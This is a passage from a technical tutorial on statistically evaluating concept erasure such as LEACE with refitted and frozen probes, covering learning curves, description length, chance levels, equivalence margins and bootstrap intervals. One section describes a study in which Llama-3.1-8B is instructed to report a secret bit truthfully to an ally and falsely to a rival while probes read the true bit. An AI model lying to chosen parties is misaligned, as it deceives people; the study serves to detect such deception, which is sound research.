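The researchers fixed C in advance, so they could not tune it on the test data. But C = 1 gives a light penalty, since the formula divides the penalty by the number of examples. This probably mattered little for the face photographs, where each attacker trained on roughly 23,000 images. The attackers in the X-ray study had far fewer images, so a stronger penalty might have revealed more linear leakage there.

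### How the number of examples limits the probe

Even a perfectly trained probe must estimate the direction of the residual from its own sample. In the running example, the geometry determines how much this matters.

1. Let r be the difference between the class means that remains after erasure. With 10,000 eraser-fitting examples and a concept that was strong to begin with, its squared length is about 767 × 4/10,000, or 0.307, so its length is 0.554.
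2. A class-mean probe estimates r from m new examples, half from each class. Each class mean has a sampling variance of 2/m in every dimension, so their difference has a variance of 4/m. Over 767 dimensions, the squared length of the error is about 767 × 4/m.
3. In so many dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to r. The true residual and the error therefore form the two short sides of a right triangle, with the estimate as the long side. If θ is the angle between the estimate and r, then cos θ = ‖r‖ / √(‖r‖² + 767 × 4/m).
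4. Along the estimated direction, the class means are only ‖r‖ cos θ apart, while the standard deviation within each class is still 1. Held-out accuracy is therefore Φ(‖r‖ cos θ / 2), apart from a negligible error in the threshold.

Because r comes from the estimation error of 10,000 examples, the cosine simplifies to √(m / (m + 10,000)). The last column of the table includes the extra factor for least squares.

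| Probe-fitting examples | cos θ for the class-mean probe | Accuracy of the class-mean probe | Accuracy of unpenalised least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| 2,500 | 0.45 | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.58 | 56.4% | 55.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 60.9% | 60.9% |

Every row uses the same representations. With 1,000 examples, the class-mean probe achieves about a third of the available advantage over chance, and even with 10,000 it is still three points below the limit.

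This reasoning can be checked against a simulation by Jin and colleagues, in which the data had 1,024 independent Gaussian dimensions and the sign of the first determined the label. After they deleted the class-mean difference estimated from 8,000 examples, a logistic probe trained on 2,000 other examples had an average AUROC of 0.572. The same geometry predicts about 0.58 for a class-mean probe trained on 2,000 examples and about 0.69 for a probe aimed exactly at the residual, so the logistic probe detected less than half of the leakage.

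A single score cannot show how much the probe has missed, so a *learning curve*, the held-out score for increasing numbers of probe-fitting examples, is better. In the running example, one could train probes on 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples and score each on the same 2,000 held-out examples. The expected accuracies are 53.7%, 54.9%, 56.4% and 57.8%. The curve is still rising at 10,000 examples, so more data would reveal more leakage. When the data are grouped, for example by person, the subsets should consist of whole groups, because adding more photographs of the same people would make the curve level off too early.

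Under the example's assumptions, we can also use the formula to estimate the limit from a probe's score. If a class-mean probe scores 57.8% after training on 10,000 examples, the estimated limit is 60.9%. A test score one standard error lower or higher would change the estimate to 59.9% or 62.0%. This is only a rough guide for real representations, because their dimensions have unequal variances and are correlated.

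### Prequential description length

The *prequential description length* condenses a learning curve into one number. Voita and Titov proposed it for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

She sends the first block of labels without any help from a probe, which costs one bit per label if there are two classes. Both of them then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predicted probabilities to encode the next block, so a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S and there are K classes, the total is

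L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels of block i + 1, given their representations)

where p_i comes from the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

Each block's contribution to the description length is the cross-entropy of a probe on examples it has not yet seen. The total is therefore the area under a learning curve that plots cross-entropy instead of accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a version that updates the probe after every label. A concept that a probe can learn from a few hundred examples has a shorter description than one that requires thousands, even if both probes end up equally accurate.

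Description length is useful when erasure slows learning without preventing it. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) used it to judge how much demographic information remained in text representations. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) applied LEACE to image datasets and trained nonlinear networks on the erased data. Description length increased consistently across architectures, even though the networks could still learn from features that LEACE leaves.

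*EigenNoise* (2022) prefers description length to accuracy partly because it is more stable across random starting weights and training settings. That stability is doubtful after erasure. In the running example, sending 10,000 labels takes 10,000 bits without a probe and would take only about 170 fewer with a probe whose weights are ideally scaled. An unpenalised probe is overconfident. Even after 10,000 examples, when its accuracy is 57.5%, its expected cross-entropy is no better than that of a constant prediction, and with fewer examples its cross-entropy is worse. Its total description length would therefore exceed 10,000 bits, which could be mistaken for complete erasure. To avoid this, the penalty should be tuned by cross-entropy within the examples already sent, and the learning curve for accuracy or AUROC should appear beside the total.

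### Numerical precision

In exact arithmetic, LEACE makes the erased direction constant, but computers round their results, so a tiny copy of the original signal may remain. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits and double precision about sixteen. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) reports a similar calculation for networks whose outputs must satisfy linear equations. Repeating the projections in double precision reduced the average violation of the equations from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁵.

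Even a trace of 10⁻⁷ can matter, because rounding can shrink the distance between the class means and the spread within each class by the same factor. If the original means were two standard deviations apart, a probe with a weight ten million times larger could, in the worst case, recover the full 84.1% accuracy. The penalty in He and colleagues' specification effectively rules out such a large weight, but an unpenalised solver can use one. Whitening the erased data before training the probe can enlarge the trace itself, so a penalty may not prevent the problem. The erasure would then look much worse than it is.

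The remedy is to convert the representations to double precision before fitting the eraser, then apply the eraser and train the probe at that precision. The network can still compute the representations in 16 bits, because the eraser is fitted to the values the network produces. Rounding the erased vectors to single precision for storage is also safe in principle, because rounding adds no information about the concept. Any whitening step should discard directions with almost no variance instead of enlarging them.

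Double precision probably also explains why He and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the eraser's own data. The gradient at zero weights would have been around 10⁻¹⁵, below their stopping tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. A solver that starts at zero would stop there and give every example the same score, which produces an AUROC of 0.5. In single precision, the gradient could exceed the tolerance, and the solver would then move the weights away from zero. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, even tiny weights could change it.

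A direct check is to compute the covariance between the erased representations and the label on the sample used to fit the eraser. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that the largest value was 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ after LEACE removed a continuous quantity, so rounding was not a problem. On held-out data, the share of variance explained by a refitted probe fell from 0.903 to −0.000025, with an interval entirely below zero. A constant prediction would also score slightly below zero, because one sample's average fits another sample slightly worse than that sample's own average does. The probe's result was guaranteed if it was trained on the same split as the eraser.

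### Refitted and frozen probes

Refitting is necessary to find out whether a concept remains readable, but it complicates comparisons between conditions such as prompts or training checkpoints. A difference between two refitted scores may come from the representations or from the probes. The alternative is a *frozen probe*, trained once in a reference condition and applied unchanged to the others.

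In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) tested probes on a model without any erasure. He gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and instructed it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He worded the instruction in 15 ways and ran 1,000 trials with each. He trained the probes to read the true bit on trials with an ally and scored them on trials with a rival.

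When Jayabahu refitted the probe for each of 14 wordings, AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single frozen probe, trained on the remaining wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

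The cause was an ambiguity in the training labels. The true bit and the answer the model should give are identical with an ally, so a probe can track either one and look perfect, but they are opposites with a rival. A small change in the representations could therefore make a refitted probe switch from tracking one to tracking the other. Jayabahu did not test whether the result depended on the type of probe or the reference wording, so the narrow range of the frozen scores may partly reflect a lucky choice.

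Sampling error can make refitted probes differ even when the labels are unambiguous. In the running example, two class-mean probes trained on separate sets of 10,000 examples would have the same expected score, 57.8%. But the angle between their directions would be about 60 degrees, and they would disagree on about a third of the test examples. Because the differences between their weights would come from sampling error, they would not be evidence of anything about the network.

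Frozen probes can also mislead, as the old probe did in the four-point example. When Jayabahu moved a frozen probe to a task in which the model had to work out the bit for itself, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted for that task reached 1.000. Jin and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in a video model after replacing the 50 most predictive of its 1,024 representation coordinates with their averages. At one layer, this lowered an existing probe's AUROC by 0.068 more than replacing 50 random coordinates did, but it caused no extra drop for a freshly trained probe.

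Jayabahu recommends reporting scores from both frozen and refitted probes when comparing conditions. For prompts or checkpoints that share one eraser, a frozen probe shows whether the same direction still carries the concept, and a refitted probe shows whether any direction does. Comparing erasers requires refitted probes. If two erasers are estimated from separate samples of 10,000 examples, their estimation errors are independent, so their residuals point in almost perpendicular directions. A probe trained on one eraser's output would score about 50% on the other's, even though a refitted probe would reach 57.8% on both.

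## The score and the chance level

A held-out accuracy of 57.8% is easy to interpret in the running example because the two classes are the same size, so guessing gets 50%. When one class is rare, as with the chest tubes, plain accuracy can hide a leak that other scores show clearly.

### Five scores for one leak

Suppose 10% of examples have the concept, and a probe refitted after erasure gives every example a score. Within each class, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and the class means are one apart. The table compares this probe with one that has learned nothing.

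| Measure | Probe that has learned nothing | Probe that has found the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at the most accurate threshold | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, with the threshold halfway between the class averages | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| Adjusted balanced accuracy, at the same threshold | 0 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Reduction in cross-entropy | 0 bits | 0.06 bits |

The chance level for accuracy is the share of the largest class, here 90%. At the threshold that maximises accuracy, in a test sample of 2,000, the probe finds only about 9 of the 200 positive examples and wrongly flags 6 of the 1,800 negative ones, a net gain of three correct answers over labelling every example negative. Accuracy suits concepts with classes of similar size. Avitan and colleagues report it as the difference from the majority share.

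*Balanced accuracy* averages the accuracies on the two classes, so a probe that ignores the representation scores 50% however rare the concept is. *Adjusted balanced accuracy* is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) requires an adjusted balanced accuracy below 0.1 for strong erasure, or a balanced accuracy below 55%.

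Both versions still depend on the threshold. Pont and Garth train their probes without class weights, and in the 10% example such a probe would end up with the high threshold. Its adjusted balanced accuracy would be 0.04, low enough to pass their test. The problem is smaller in their own experiments, where the two classes are similar in size in three of the four training sets. In the fourth, the concept to erase is a water background, which about a quarter of the bird pictures have.

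AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive example scores higher, counting ties as half. It doesn't require a threshold. This makes it suitable for rare concepts and for comparing concepts that differ in frequency. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance, AUROC is Φ(δ/√2), where δ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. Under this assumption, the running example's 57.8% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of 0.61.

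Cross-entropy also takes the probe's confidence into account. As in the description length, a correct label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The best constant predictor gives each class its overall share, which costs 1 bit per example for balanced classes and 0.469 bits for a 90/10 split. The reduction that the best probe of a given type achieves is the *usable information*, or V-information, where V stands for the permitted set of probes:

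usable information = cross-entropy of the best constant − cross-entropy of the best probe in V

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, call a representation guarded if its usable information is below a small number ε. This score matches the LEACE theorem most closely, because cross-entropy is a convex loss. Dividing the score by the constant predictor's cross-entropy, an option Pont and Garth mention, makes concepts easier to compare. In the 10% example, the probe removes 13% of the uncertainty about the label. The measured reduction in cross-entropy can be negative on held-out data if the probe is overconfident.

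### Equal means with 95% accuracy

The guarantee from equal class means covers convex losses but not accuracy. For example, a one-dimensional representation could have two classes of equal size, with all of class A at 0, 90% of class B at −1 and the other 10% of class B at +9. Both means are 0, so LEACE would leave the data unchanged. Yet a classifier that assigns everything below −0.5 to B and the rest to A gets all of A and 90% of B right, for an overall accuracy of 95%.

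Logistic regression does not find this threshold. Moving its weight slightly from zero in the useful direction lowers the loss on each B example at −1. It raises the loss on each B example at +9 by about nine times as much, but there are a ninth as many of them, so the effects cancel and the gradient is zero. Because the loss is strictly convex, its only minimum is at a weight of zero.

If we keep the threshold and use the score −x − 0.5 in the logistic formula, with positive scores meaning B, the classifier is right 95% of the time, but its average cross-entropy is 1.34 bits, compared with 1 bit for a constant prediction. The classifier gives A a probability close to 1 for the examples at +9, which belong to B. Each of them adds nearly 14 bits to the total cross-entropy but counts as only one mistake in the accuracy.

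He and colleagues note that under AUROC, too, a linear score can be informative even when the means are equal. Ranking the examples from lowest to highest x puts B before A in 90% of pairs. In a finite probe-fitting sample, the means would differ slightly by chance, so the fitted weight would be tiny instead of zero. The held-out AUROC would be 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the sign of that weight.

Ravfogel and colleagues give another case in which accuracy and loss diverge. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 51% is never wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.03 bits better than that of a constant prediction. This is less worrying for a linear probe, because scaling up its weights can bring the loss close to zero. The gap would appear only if a penalty or early stopping kept the weights small. Rescaling the weights doesn't help in the example with A and B.

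Accuracy remains useful because it bounds how much a later linear classifier's decisions can differ between the two classes. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that if no linear classifier can predict a balanced concept with more than 50% + ε accuracy, then the rates at which any linear binary classifier gives a positive prediction for the two classes differ by at most 2ε. For example, if no linear classifier can predict gender with more than 52% accuracy, a linear hiring classifier would select men and women at rates that differ by at most four percentage points. But the bound depends on the accuracy of the *best* linear classifier, which a fitted logistic regression may not reach.

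### The label-shuffling null

A probe that has learned nothing rarely scores exactly at chance on a finite test sample. Shuffling the labels shows how far above chance such a probe can score by luck.

1. Apply the eraser to the probe-fitting and test samples as usual.
2. Shuffle the concept labels in the probe-fitting sample, so that they have no relation to the representations.
3. Train a new probe on the shuffled labels with the same settings, and score it against the true labels of the test sample.
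4. Repeat this many times and take an upper percentile of the scores, such as the 97.5th, as the noise level.

In the running example, the shuffled probes would average 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the noise level would be about 52.3%. The real probe's 57.8% is far above that level.

Retraining in step 3 is important because repeating the whole procedure on shuffled labels tests whether any classifier can learn to beat chance, as *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains. Keeping the trained probe and shuffling only the test labels would test only that probe.

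If each person contributes several examples with the same label, the shuffle should assign new labels to whole people. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) shuffled diagnoses this way in both the training and the test data. When the same people appear in both, a classifier that only recognises individuals can still do well, because each person has the same false diagnosis in both. A null distribution centred above chance therefore suggests that the two samples share people. Shuffling only the labels used to fit the probe would not reveal this overlap.

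He and colleagues set their noise margins by shuffling the concept labels. They measured AUROC among images with the same value of a second label, such as a diagnosis, and shuffled only within those groups, which preserved the association between the two labels. Each margin was the larger of 0.02 and the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled AUROC minus 0.5.

- **CelebA:** 10 pairs of attributes, four encoders and 10 shuffles for each combination gave a margin of 0.0233. The researchers used only the people they had set aside for exploratory work.
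- **Chest X-rays:** 20 shuffles with one encoder gave a margin of 0.0785. The researchers calculated it after fixing their analysis plan and before looking at any outcome.

Scarce data probably explain much of the difference. Each X-ray test fold had only 34 images with a chest tube but no collapsed lung, and comparisons involving those images carried about half the weight in the score. The X-ray margin is also imprecise. With 20 shuffles, the 97.5th percentile falls between the two highest scores, so one unusually high score can move it considerably. The number of shuffles also limits the p-value. According to *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), a p-value cannot be smaller than one divided by the number of possible shuffles, which would be 0.05 with 20 shuffles. Linear probes train quickly, so several hundred shuffles are usually practical.

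The imprecision matters for borderline results. After LEACE, the logistic-regression attacker in He et al. reached an AUROC of 0.606 among patients with the same diagnosis (95% interval 0.572 to 0.634). The noise level of 0.5785 lies inside that interval.

### Reference erasures

A noise level is enough to judge whether a leak is detectable, but not how much effect the eraser had. Measuring that effect requires comparing the score with the scores of two other probes, one trained before the erasure and one trained after removing a random direction.

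In the running example, if the original class means are two standard deviations apart, a class-mean probe trained on 10,000 unedited examples scores 83.2%. After LEACE it scores 57.8%, so 23% of its advantage over chance remains. He and colleagues calculate the same kind of ratio from AUROC and call it *retention*:

retention = (AUROC after erasure − 0.5) / (AUROC before erasure − 0.5)

For the running example, this gives 26% instead of 23%, so retention figures are comparable only if they use the same score.

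How strict a fixed cut-off is depends on the score before erasure. Before erasure, Pont and Garth's probes had an adjusted balanced accuracy of 0.80 for the background of bird pictures and 0.42 for mentions of gender in online comments. Their limit of 0.1 after erasure is therefore an eighth of the first score but almost a quarter of the second.

Removing random directions, the control in the BERT part-of-speech experiment, also works for probes. Deleting one random direction out of 768 hardly changes the running example's 83.2% accuracy, so LEACE's effect comes from its choice of direction. The control becomes more informative as an eraser deletes more directions. Deleting 360 random directions would lower the best possible probe's accuracy from 84.1% to 76.7%, so an eraser that deleted 360 directions and only lowered it to 77% would be no better than random deletion. An easy way to build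 the control is to fit LEACE on shuffled labels, which removes a random direction in whitened coordinates.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues compared concept erasure with random erasure by measuring the effect on language models instead of probes. Removing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the increase was specific to part of speech.

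### Equivalence margins

A substantial leak may remain even when a probe's score is "not significantly above chance." If a probe gets 52% right on 200 balanced test examples, the standard error is 3.5 points and the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 59%. That interval includes both chance (50%) and the running example's 57.8%.

Showing that leakage is small requires choosing a margin and ruling out anything larger. The usual method is an *equivalence test* made of two one-sided tests, often called TOST. At the 5% level, this means checking whether a 90% interval for the difference from chance lies inside the margin. The interval could come from a bootstrap. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, classifies a result as equivalent if the interval lies wholly inside the margin, different if it lies wholly outside, and inconclusive otherwise.

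A difference can be statistically detectable and still fall within the margin. He and colleagues compared LEACE with a variant that equalises the class means separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. With one encoder, the variant's AUROC within diagnosis groups was 0.025 higher, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.046. The interval excludes zero, but the increase is below their margin of 0.0785. They call this a detection margin, "not a tolerance for additional leakage". Noise is a poor basis for a tolerance because a smaller dataset produces a larger margin without making the patients less identifiable.

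Researchers have set margins beforehand in different ways. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) used a margin of five percentage points because this was slightly above the variation of three to four points between training runs, and because the researchers judged that an attacker would not care about a smaller difference. The second reason is more relevant to erasure. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes using a margin of 0.03, which was twice a tolerance taken from differences between layers.

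For a balanced concept, the bound on yes-or-no decisions gives a practical way to choose the margin. If users can accept a gap of at most four points between the groups, the margin for the best linear accuracy is two points. The margin then determines the size of the test sample. If a probe is truly at chance, a test with 2,000 examples has only about a 56% probability of showing that its accuracy is less than two points above 50%. Raising this probability to 80% takes about 3,900 examples.

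Avitan and colleagues count a probe as "at chance" if its accuracy is within 0.5 points of the majority share. Their text experiments have 2,400 test examples each, so the standard error for a balanced concept is about one point. A probe that guesses at random would fall within 0.5 points less than 40% of the time, and a probe that picks up a real leak of a point or two could fall there by luck. Avitan and colleagues also use test scores to choose among successive versions of each erasure, which makes a lucky result more likely.

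If nobody set a margin in advance, the researcher can still report the smallest margin that the 90% interval fits within. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls these values "exclusion bounds" because they rule out larger effects without establishing that smaller ones are harmless. It also reports the effect that a study would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or 3.1 percentage points for 2,000 balanced test examples.

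Even a successful equivalence test applies only to the probe the researcher trained. In the running example, a large enough test sample would establish that the least-squares probe fitted on 1,000 examples scores within two points of chance, even though better probes detect a much larger leak.

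## Bootstrap intervals from the held-out data

The 57.8% in the running example comes from 2,000 test examples, and another 2,000 would give a slightly different figure. A bootstrap estimates this variation by drawing many artificial test samples from the real one. It works for any score, including AUROC and balanced accuracy.

### The percentile bootstrap

1. Freeze the eraser and the refitted probe. Run both on the test sample once, and store each example's label and the probe's score for it.
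2. Draw 2,000 examples from the 2,000 with replacement. Some will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Recompute the accuracy or AUROC on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

You can check the bootstrap code on accuracy, because the binomial formula gives the standard error directly as √(p(1 − p)/n). For 57.8% on 2,000 examples, this is 1.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 55.6% to 60.0%. The bootstrap's endpoints should agree to within about 0.1 or 0.2 points, the random error of a percentile taken from 1,000 resamples. On 200 test examples, the interval would be about 51% to 65%, which barely excludes chance. For the corresponding AUROC of 0.61, a bootstrap on 2,000 examples would give about 0.58 to 0.63.

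A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, a property called *coverage*. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 examples and found that percentile bootstrap intervals often have lower coverage than this, especially when the true proportion is close to 1. This problem affects the score before erasure more than the score after it. If a probe gets all 50 test examples right before erasure, every resample is also 100% correct and the interval has no width.

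The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 50 correct answers out of 50, the interval runs from 93% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends intervals of this kind over the normal approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred examples. For scores that have no formula for such an interval, Anglin adds one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. This brought coverage for simple proportions to 95% or more throughout the simulations.

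The number of examples needed for a reliable interval also depends on the score. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared interval methods on 24 medical imaging tasks and found that this number ranged from a few dozen to several thousand. Scores that average over classes needed more than scores that average over examples. Balanced accuracy averages over classes, so half of it comes from accuracy on the rare class. With 200 positive and 1,800 negative test examples, a balanced accuracy of 69% has a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 if the 2,000 examples were split equally.

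### Resampling people instead of examples

Resampling individual examples treats them as independent. If several come from the same person, the probe tends to get them all right or all wrong, so the interval is too narrow. A *cluster bootstrap* draws people with replacement and keeps every example from each person drawn. The unit drawn should be the one that the data split kept together, such as the patient or the document.

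Suppose the 2,000 test examples come from 100 people with 20 examples each, and the probe still scores 57.8%. If the probe's scores for two examples from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, then under a normal model the correlation between getting each one right is about 0.33. By the survey-sampling formula, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.33, or about 7.3, times as large as for independent examples. The standard error rises to 3.0 points, and the interval widens to about 52% to 64%.

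In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) had a language model attempt each of 367 maths problems eight times, and counted how often it reached a correct answer and then ended with a wrong one. This happened in 100 of 2,936 attempts, or 3.4%. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of 2.7% to 4.1%. But ten problems produced 40% of these cases, and the variance was 2.6 times what it would be if attempts were independent. Resampling whole problems gave a wider interval of 2.4% to 4.5%.

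*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. It also cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes a cluster bootstrap.

Even the cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. It slightly underestimates the variation between groups, and it doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating that variation from so few of them. By the usual small-sample correction, the interval is about 2% too narrow with 100 people and 9% with 20. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, the interval's coverage was below 90% when there were fewer than 20 people.

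A *hierarchical bootstrap* draws people and then redraws examples within each person. At 20 people it reached 94.7% coverage, compared with 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap, both with artificial observations added. Its coverage is higher partly because redrawing within people counts the variation inside each person twice, an error that widens the interval by about 10% in that simulation and offsets the shortfall. With only three texts per person, the double counting widens the interval by more than 20%, and Anglin found the hierarchical interval too wide there.

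### Comparing two erasers on the same test sample

A *paired bootstrap* is the appropriate way to compare two erasers tested on the same examples. The procedure repeatedly resamples the test examples, scores both refitted probes on each resample and records the difference in their scores. Percentiles of these differences give the endpoints of the interval. Some test examples are hard for both probes, and pairing cancels the effect of drawing more or fewer of them.

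Suppose two probes disagree on 100 of the 2,000 test examples, and the first is right on 65 of these and the second on 35. The first is 1.5 points more accurate. Let dᵢ be 1 if only the first probe is right on example i, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the paired standard error as √(Var(dᵢ)/n), which is 0.5 points here, so the interval for the difference is 0.5 to 2.5 points. Resampling separately for each probe would give a standard error of 1.6 points and an interval from −1.6 to 4.6.

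Pairing helps less when the probes disagree often. In the running example, if two erasers are fitted on separate samples of 10,000, their refitted probes disagree on about a third of the test examples, even when both probes train on the same probe-fitting sample. The standard error is then 1.3 points with pairing and 1.6 without it.

Comparing more than two erasers requires a test for each pair, which raises the chance of a false positive. *evalci* can adjust the pairwise p-values with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. Another option is a single test for any difference among the erasers. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a repeated-measures analysis of variance for language models, which is equivalent to the paired test when there are only two models.

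### A full example with photographs and X-rays

He and colleagues used cluster and paired resampling together. In each of 1,000 resamples, they drew people (for the CelebA photographs) or patients (for the X-rays) with replacement within each of the five test folds. They then recomputed the AUROC in each fold and the weights for averaging the folds. They used the same draws for the unedited representations, LEACE and the variant that equalises means within each diagnosis.

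Among patients with the same diagnosis, the linear attacker's AUROC on the X-rays was 0.606 after LEACE and 0.624 after the variant. The intervals for these two scores overlap for much of their length, but the interval for the paired difference, 0.004 to 0.033, excludes zero.

On CelebA, the researchers wanted to draw conclusions about attributes in general, beyond the 85 pairs they tested, so each resample also redrew the attributes to be erased, keeping together all pairs that shared an erased attribute. Redrawing the attributes probably accounts for most of the intervals' width. For one encoder, the interval for average AUROC ran from 0.863 to 0.933, even though the data included 161,840 photographs of 8,142 people.

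The researchers also used the resamples to calculate p-values. Let T be the observed score, T* the score in a resample and c the boundary that the true score should exceed. The differences T* − T show how far a score strays by chance. Centring them on c shows what scores to expect if the true value lay exactly on the boundary. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of resamples and b is the number in which T* − T is at least T − c. In the running example with only 200 test examples, the score is 7.8 points above 50%, or 2.2 standard errors. About 13 of 1,000 resamples would exceed the original score by that much, for a p-value of 0.014. The added ones prevent a p-value of zero. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible value is 1/1,001. He and colleagues adjusted for three tests on the X-rays, so the smallest p-value they could report was 0.003.

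Only 356 of the 1,000 resamples were valid in the CelebA test that compared how much LEACE and the variant damage a linear classifier for a permitted attribute. The analysis plan included a pair of attributes only if every test fold had at least 100 photographs of each combination, such as smiling with glasses and smiling without. The bootstrap reapplied this rule to every resample and discarded the resample if any of the 85 pairs failed. A combination with just over 100 photographs often drops below 100 in a resample.

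These 356 resamples are not a random selection, because rare combinations tend to be well represented in them. The researchers compared valid and discarded resamples on three other statistics. Two had nearly identical distributions, and the third differed by about 0.15 standard deviations. Having fewer resamples probably did not decide the result, since the smallest possible p-value was 1/357 and a clear effect could still have been significant. The smallest p-value observed among the four encoders was 0.014, which corresponds to four of the 356 resamples, and Holm's method raised it to 0.056.

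It is safer to apply eligibility rules once, to the original data. If a resample might contain too few people with a rare concept, one can draw the people with and without it separately to keep the size of each group fixed.

### Variation outside the interval

All these intervals describe one eraser and one trained probe. André and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about a whole learning procedure, which also depends on the training data, the random starting weights and the settings. Intervals for a single eraser suit a hospital that releases data through that eraser, while intervals for the whole procedure suit a researcher who compares erasure methods. In their study, He and colleagues list the missing variation from retraining as a limitation.

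A bootstrap interval that leaves out a source of variation can miss the true value far more often than it should. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers. Intervals from a bootstrap that resampled only the repeated attempts at each task contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Resampling the task configurations as well raised this to 56%, still far below the nominal 95%.

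In the running example, the omitted sources happen to be small.

| What varies | Standard deviation of the held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| The 2,000 test examples | 1.1 points |
| The 10,000 eraser-fitting examples | 0.3 points |
| The 10,000 probe-fitting examples | 0.2 points |

The three together come to about 1.2 points, so including them barely widens the interval. The estimation errors spread over 767 independent dimensions, so their total length hardly changes from one sample to the next. It varies more in real data from a limited number of people.

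A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests how much refitting can matter. They trained one probe to predict whether a model's current answer was correct and another to predict whether its final answer would be. They then trained another network to predict how each probe's output would change as the model went on reasoning. The predictability scores for the two probes differed by 0.036, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.063, which they note leaves out variation from refitting. The interval's width implies a standard deviation of about 0.014 from resampling the data. Refitting the network that predicts the changes produced a standard deviation of 0.014 to 0.037 on a closely related score, and even the low end of that range would widen the interval enough to include zero.

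### Repeating the split

Repeating the whole experiment is the most direct way to include every source of uncertainty. Each repetition randomly reassigns the people or other groups to the three samples, fits a new eraser, and trains and scores a new probe. In the running example, 50 repetitions would give scores with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. This is the uncertainty in the score from a single split, including the effect of which split was chosen.

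Dividing the standard deviation across the 50 splits by √50 gives 0.15 points, which understates the standard error of the average because all the splits reuse the same 22,000 examples. Even 22,000 independent test answers would give a standard error of 0.33 points.

One can isolate the effect of the probe's training data by changing only the people in the probe-fitting sample while keeping the eraser and the test sample fixed. The same approach works for the eraser, except that the probe must also be retrained each time.

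### Refitting inside the bootstrap

Instead of making new splits, one can resample the training groups and refit the probe. In each round, one draws people with replacement from the probe-fitting sample, trains a new probe on them, then draws people from the test sample and computes the probe's score on them.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) used both frozen and refitted resampling. Lu looked for directions in language models' representations that separate correct from incorrect answers, or answers the model endorses from those it rejects. Lu fitted the directions on maths questions and tested them on questions about films, and vice versa. For curves across all layers, Lu resampled only the test questions and kept each direction fixed. For the main results, Lu resampled the fitting and test questions independently and recomputed the directions in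 each of 1,000 rounds. Recomputing them took little compute because each direction is a simple combination of class means.

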